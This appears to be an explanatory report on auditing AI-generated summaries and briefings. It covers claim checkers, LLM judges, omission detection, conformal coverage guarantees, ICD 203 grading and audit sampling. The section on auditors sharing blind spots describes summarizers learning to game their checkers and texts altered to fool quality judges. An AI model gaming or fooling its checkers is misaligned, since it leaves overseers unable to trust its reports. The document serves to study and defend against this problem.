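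A one-page summary has room for only 12 facts, so it can't score 100 percent. The best selection would include all five critical facts and seven ordinary ones, for a score of 22/30, or 73 percent. Poor selection therefore accounts for 20 points of the shortfall, and the length limit accounts for the other 27.

Now suppose the summary also says that the fans will "almost certainly" clear the smoke, where the source says "likely." A strict auditor would count this claim as unsupported, but precision would fall only to 11/12, or 92 percent, which doesn't look alarming. A separate score for wording makes the problem easier to see. The midpoints of the ICD 203 bands for "likely" and "almost certain" are 67.5 and 97 percent, so the summary has raised the stated probability by 29.5 percentage points.

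Percentage points understate changes close to certainty. The odds at the two midpoints are about 2 to 1 and 32 to 1, so the new wording has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16. Going from "unlikely" to "likely" is a bigger shift in points (35), but it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 4. Auditors should also list each shift with its direction instead of averaging them, because a claim that became firmer and one that became weaker could cancel out.

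In the sixth step, the auditor finds that both fan tests come from the same source, which has a stake in the result, and that the page leaves out the option of admitting only cars. In the last step, people who read the full report would probably choose that option, while people who read the page would let the trucks in. The audit needs several readers for each text, because some differences in their decisions are only noise.

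Adding one sentence would fix most of the summary's problems: "The fan maker ran both tests, using a burning car rather than a truck, and the fire service wants to admit only cars at first." This would raise critical coverage to 100 percent and still keep the summary to one page.

### How software traces claims

Software can do much of the third step. Most checkers first split the summary into single claims, because one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), which researchers still use, both work this way. FActScore split biographies into claims and looked up each one in Wikipedia, while SAFE used web searches.

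Looking a claim up elsewhere tests whether it is true, not whether it is faithful to the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers used only the source, but their scores recovered when checkers could use outside knowledge. Human writers more often add correct background, which a source-only check counts as an error. The source-only check is still the right one for the tunnel, because the minister needs to know what the engineers found. Useful background can stay in the briefing if it has its own citation.

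Published "hallucination rates" can mislead buyers for a similar reason. Many measure how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it is asked, without any documents, a question it can't answer from memory. A model may copy an engineer's figures perfectly even if it guesses wildly about obscure history, or omit the fire service's objection even if it declines every hard quiz question. A more relevant test supplies the document. The grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, scores whether answers are consistent with the text provided.

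Once a checker has a list of claims, it can compare them with the source in several ways:

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A small model estimates the probability that the source implies the claim | Evidence spread over many pages, and small changes in certainty |
| Question answering | Software writes questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers | Anything that no question asks about |
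| LLM judge | An LLM reads both texts and gives a verdict | Mistakes that the judge would make itself |

*Faithful by Design* used entailment to score its summaries of clinical trials. A model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence. A summary's score was the share of its sentences above 50 percent, so a sentence at 51 percent counted as much as one at 99 percent.

All three methods, used this way, could give the original tunnel summary a perfect score because they check only what the summary contains. Question answering can also find omissions if the software writes its questions from the report and looks for answers in the summary. For example, it would find no answer to "What did the tests burn?" in the tunnel summary.

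### How well checkers agree with people

Researchers often test checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported. The score is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of supported claims that pass + share of unsupported claims that the checker catches).

Percent agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a checker because most claims are usually fine. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a different grading task. GPT-5 agreed with human graders on 94 percent of 130 items but caught only one of the eight failures, so its balanced accuracy was about 56 percent, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them on 96 percent of the items and caught six of the eight failures.

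*HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average score of 77.6 percent on LLM-AggreFact for Qwen3-32B, an open model, with scores from 60 to 90 percent on the individual sets. Suppose a checker is right 78 percent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, and that 50 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported. It would catch 39 of the 50 but also flag 209 supported claims, so only about one flag in six would be a real error. Only about 1.5 percent of the claims it passes would be unsupported, compared with 5 percent before checking. A checker like this can help a person decide which claims to check, but it shouldn't delete sentences by itself.

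Some of the checkers' apparent errors come from faulty labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and wrong labels in the benchmarks used to score checkers. Qwen3-32B did somewhat better against a fresh annotation of 492 sentences in *Averaging Bias* (2026), disagreeing with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the benchmark. But there was only one annotator, and a smaller model disagreed on up to 29 percent.

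The choice of LLM judge can determine whether an audit finds any hallucinations. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two LLMs checked the same 1,000 summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5 percent. Five people then examined 100 disputed cases and agreed with Claude in 84 percent.

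Claude won't always be the better judge, because a judge that is good at one check may not be good at another. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on citations, and none was best at both deciding whether a page was relevant and deciding whether it supported the claim. An office should therefore test several judges on a few hundred of its own labeled claims before choosing one.

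LLM judges are better at comparing summarizers over many documents than at judging a single summary. Liu and colleagues found that people ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. LLM judges, which were not allowed to rank their own summaries, did so in 70 to 95 percent. Mistakes on single documents can cancel out in such totals, so a judge that compares summarizers well may still be wrong about the one summary a minister reads.

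### Finding what is missing

Checking only the claims in a summary won't reveal what it omits, and omissions can be more common than false claims. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of medical charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

Asking a model what is missing may not work well. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that the models of its time were poor at spotting text removed from a document, and did worse when less was missing. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason to give the checker a list of facts to look for, as in the second step of the audit.

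Making that list takes the most work. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to do it, using 5,000 hospital stays that doctors had summarized before LLMs were in wide use. The model predicts which sentences in the notes a doctor's summary would reflect. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and an LLM checks whether the AI summary covers each one. Any sentence the AI summary doesn't cover is a candidate omission.

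Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed 56 percent of the candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33 percent for a method in which an LLM judged the importance of every sentence. Both confirmed only 28 percent, so even experts often disagree about what a summary needs. The clinicians saw no decoys, so we don't know how readily they would have confirmed a trivial candidate.

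A government office with an archive of human-written briefings could train a similar model, but the model would also learn the conventions of those briefings. If it were trained on papers like the 2002 white paper on Iraq, it would learn to leave the names of dissenting agencies out of its summaries.

The clinicians checked what the software flagged but did not search the full records for omissions it missed. An office can estimate how many omissions a search has missed by having two people search separately. Suppose one finds 12 omissions and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second person found half of the first person's omissions (6/12), so if they work independently, the second person's 10 are probably about half of the total. That suggests 20 omissions, of which the two have found 16 and missed four. If both tend to overlook the same things, the overlap will be too large and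 the estimate too low.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, take a different approach and change the source. To check whether the tunnel summary covers the burning car, they would change "car" to, say, "bus" in the report and measure how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after:

Δ = ℓ(summary, given the original report) − ℓ(summary, given the altered report),

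where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary mentions the car, it fits the altered report less well and Δ is large. If it doesn't, Δ should be close to zero.

In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, this method ranked a summary that omitted a fact above one that kept it in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The best rival method scored 64 percent. But harmless rewording of the source also changes the probabilities, and when the researchers subtracted that effect, the figure fell to about 60 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the method is not yet good enough to rely on alone.

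An auditor should also read the summaries behind a low coverage score before anyone acts on it. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score 103 summaries. Factual accuracy averaged 99 percent, while completeness averaged 86 percent and varied far more. When the researchers read the incomplete summaries, they found that most had lost points for not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence. Clinicians also marked some summaries down over medication doses, but the summarizer had never received the medication data they expected. An audit against the supplied documents alone would have missed that gap, so the auditor should also check which documents the summarizer didn't get.

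### A statistical guarantee of coverage

A method called conformal prediction can guarantee that a given share of summaries will keep everything important. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, apply it to summaries that copy sentences from the source word for word. With 99 sample documents and a target of 90 percent, it works like this:

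1. People mark the important sentences in each sample document.
2. A model gives every sentence a score for importance.
3. For each document, software finds the highest cutoff that would still keep all the important sentences.
4. It sorts the 99 cutoffs and takes the tenth lowest. The summary of any new document keeps every sentence that scores at least this much.

The guarantee follows from ranking the cutoffs. If the new document is of the same kind as the samples, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places before, between and after the other 99. Only ten of those places are below the tenth lowest cutoff, so the summary loses an important sentence at most 10 percent of the time. The same argument applies if an office requires the summary to keep only, say, 80 percent of the important sentences.

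*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) found that the method's coverage was within one percentage point of the target on seven test datasets. But the guarantee no longer holds if an LLM rewrites the sentences into smoother prose, or if next year's documents differ from the samples. The guarantee is also an average, so an office could meet the target overall and still fail on every report that contains a dissent. Kuwahara and colleagues warn of bias if the same LLM both marks the important sentences and scores them.

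*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to summaries in an LLM's own words. Its software leaves the summary unchanged and shows the reader source sentences that are probably important and missing from it. The method guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that the software misses on average no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions. The guarantee depends on GPT-5's labels of what counts as an omission, although these agreed with clinicians' labels almost as well as the clinicians' labels agreed with each other.

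This guarantee can require a lot of reading. For radiology reports and conversations with doctors, the software showed readers between a quarter and a third of the source sentences. For longer documents with much shorter summaries, it showed 62 to 72 percent. A minister who has to read two thirds of the engineers' report has little use for the summary. Lower targets would reduce the reading but leave more omissions undetected.

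In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, the software raised the share of omissions covered from 50 to 79 percent without adding time. The share the clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60 percent. Their unaided rate is still a warning, because experts who were looking for omissions missed about half of them.

### Grading against ICD 203

An audit can also grade a briefing against the analytic standards. ODNI grades finished intelligence this way, using a four-point scale for each standard. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) noted that the document describing the scale did not seem to be public.

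Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether different people using the scale give the same grades. Postgraduate students used a slightly simplified version to grade reports about invented intelligence problems. Without training, their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. A second set of students reached 0.61 after a 45-minute exercise in which small groups discussed a sample report.

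The training probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much. For the second experiment, the researchers chose the reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, and agreement on some of those would have risen on a second try anyway. The range of uncertainty around 0.61 also includes zero. Agreement also depended on the formula for the total. When some standards counted more than others, agreement was about zero before training and 0.49 after.

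In a larger experiment published in 2019, fifteen trained raters each graded the same 64 reports. The reliability of one rater's grades was 0.37, which the researchers class as poor. Averaging three raters' grades raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. The researchers advise using at least three raters. The raters in the experiment were not intelligence professionals, who might agree more because of their experience or less because real reports are harder. The raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking, such as putting evidence and judgments under separate headings without separating them well.

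The CIA wants AI to take on some of this work. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's AI coworkers will "compare drafts against tradecraft standards", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). There appears to be no published test of how well LLMs apply ICD 203.

An LLM that reads only the draft can detect a missing source statement, or a sentence that contains both a likelihood and a confidence level. It can't determine whether "moderate confidence" is the right level, and it won't flag the tunnel summary's "almost certainly". It needs the source documents to check those. The CIA could test such a tool by taking old reports that three people have already graded, removing a caveat, a dissent or a note that sources share an origin, and seeing whether the tool's grades fall.

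### Auditors that share the writer's blind spots

If the summarizer misses why a burning car is a weak test for trucks, a copy of the same model may miss it too. It may also favor text in its own style. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), LLMs graded LLM-written reports on conflict zones. GPT gave its own reports a perfect score, while LLaMA gave the same reports 0.82, and the LLM judges generally gave higher scores than people did.

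Evidence is mixed on whether another company's model makes different mistakes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges identical evidence, and all ten sometimes declined to rule on claims that the reference labels marked as supported or refuted. But *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a test on 495 claims in which a cheaper model and a leading one were about equally accurate but made different errors. When errors differ like this, the claims on which the two models disagree are good ones for a person to check.

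*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that writing with AI may push analysts toward the most common interpretation, although the standards value dissent. An AI auditor with the same leaning might not notice that a summary has left out the less common interpretation.

An office can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting errors in summaries. Suppose it removes 100 critical facts from good summaries, and each checker catches 70 of the omissions. If their mistakes were unrelated, about nine omissions would get past both. If 25 get past both, the second checker has caught only five that the first missed, and the office should look for a different checker or a person.

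A summarizer that has learned to get high scores from its checker is harder to audit. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) suggest showing the checker two texts and asking whether both describe the same source, instead of asking which summary is better. Blurring or removing content makes the texts harder to match, which lowers the score. When they altered texts to fool the checker, ordinary quality judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67 at telling faithful texts from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance. The matching question still scored at least 0.70. But it measures how much information survives, not how important that information is, so a summary full of minor details such as lighting costs could still score well.

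### How many briefings to audit, and who picks them

A full audit takes hours, so most offices will audit only a sample of briefings. Suppose auditors examine 60 randomly chosen briefings and find no serious error. If 4.9 percent of all the briefings had one, the chance of this result would be 0.951⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. So the auditors can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 5 percent. A 5 percent rate would mean roughly 500 bad briefings a year in an office that issues 10,000. When a sample has no serious errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 clean briefings. If the auditors find one serious error among the 60, the limit rises to about 8 percent.

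This arithmetic assumes that the auditors catch every serious error in the briefings they examine. If they catch only half, as the clinicians working without software did, a clean sample of 60 is consistent with a true error rate of almost 10 percent. Planted errors can also help here by showing how much the auditors miss.

The costs below are estimates for the office with 10,000 briefings. The software estimate uses the price Lin and colleagues report for hospital summaries, 3 to 13 cents each, and the human estimates are based on three hours per audit.

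| Check | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Software looks for omissions in every briefing | $300 to $1,300 |
| One person audits 60 briefings | 180 hours |
| Three people each audit the same 60 | 540 hours |
| One person audits every briefing | 30,000 hours |

The software is so cheap that the main reason not to run it on everything is the time people spend on its false alarms. Checking claims could be even cheaper. *GauntletScore* mentions a checker that came within 2.9 points of a leading model's balanced accuracy at about 1/64 of the price. The office uses the human sample to measure how often the software is wrong.

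The people who write the briefings, or sell the summarizer, should not choose the sample, because they could pick good briefings or take extra care over the ones they know somebody will check. The decision-maker or an overseer should draw the sample at random from a complete list, after the briefings have gone out. The writers then have to keep the source documents, the instructions and the model's version for every briefing, since any briefing might be sampled. US intelligence has a precedent for outside grading, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence grades a sample of each agency's reports (Bishop, 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*).

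Congress could do the same with the Pentagon's AI-written reports by picking a few at random each year and asking for the papers behind them. It would probably also want to audit every report on the most expensive weapons. It should keep those results separate from the random sample, because reports chosen for their importance may have a different error rate from the rest. Congress would also have to restart its count whenever the Pentagon changes the model or its standard instructions, since 60 clean reports from the old system are little evidence that the new one is accurate.
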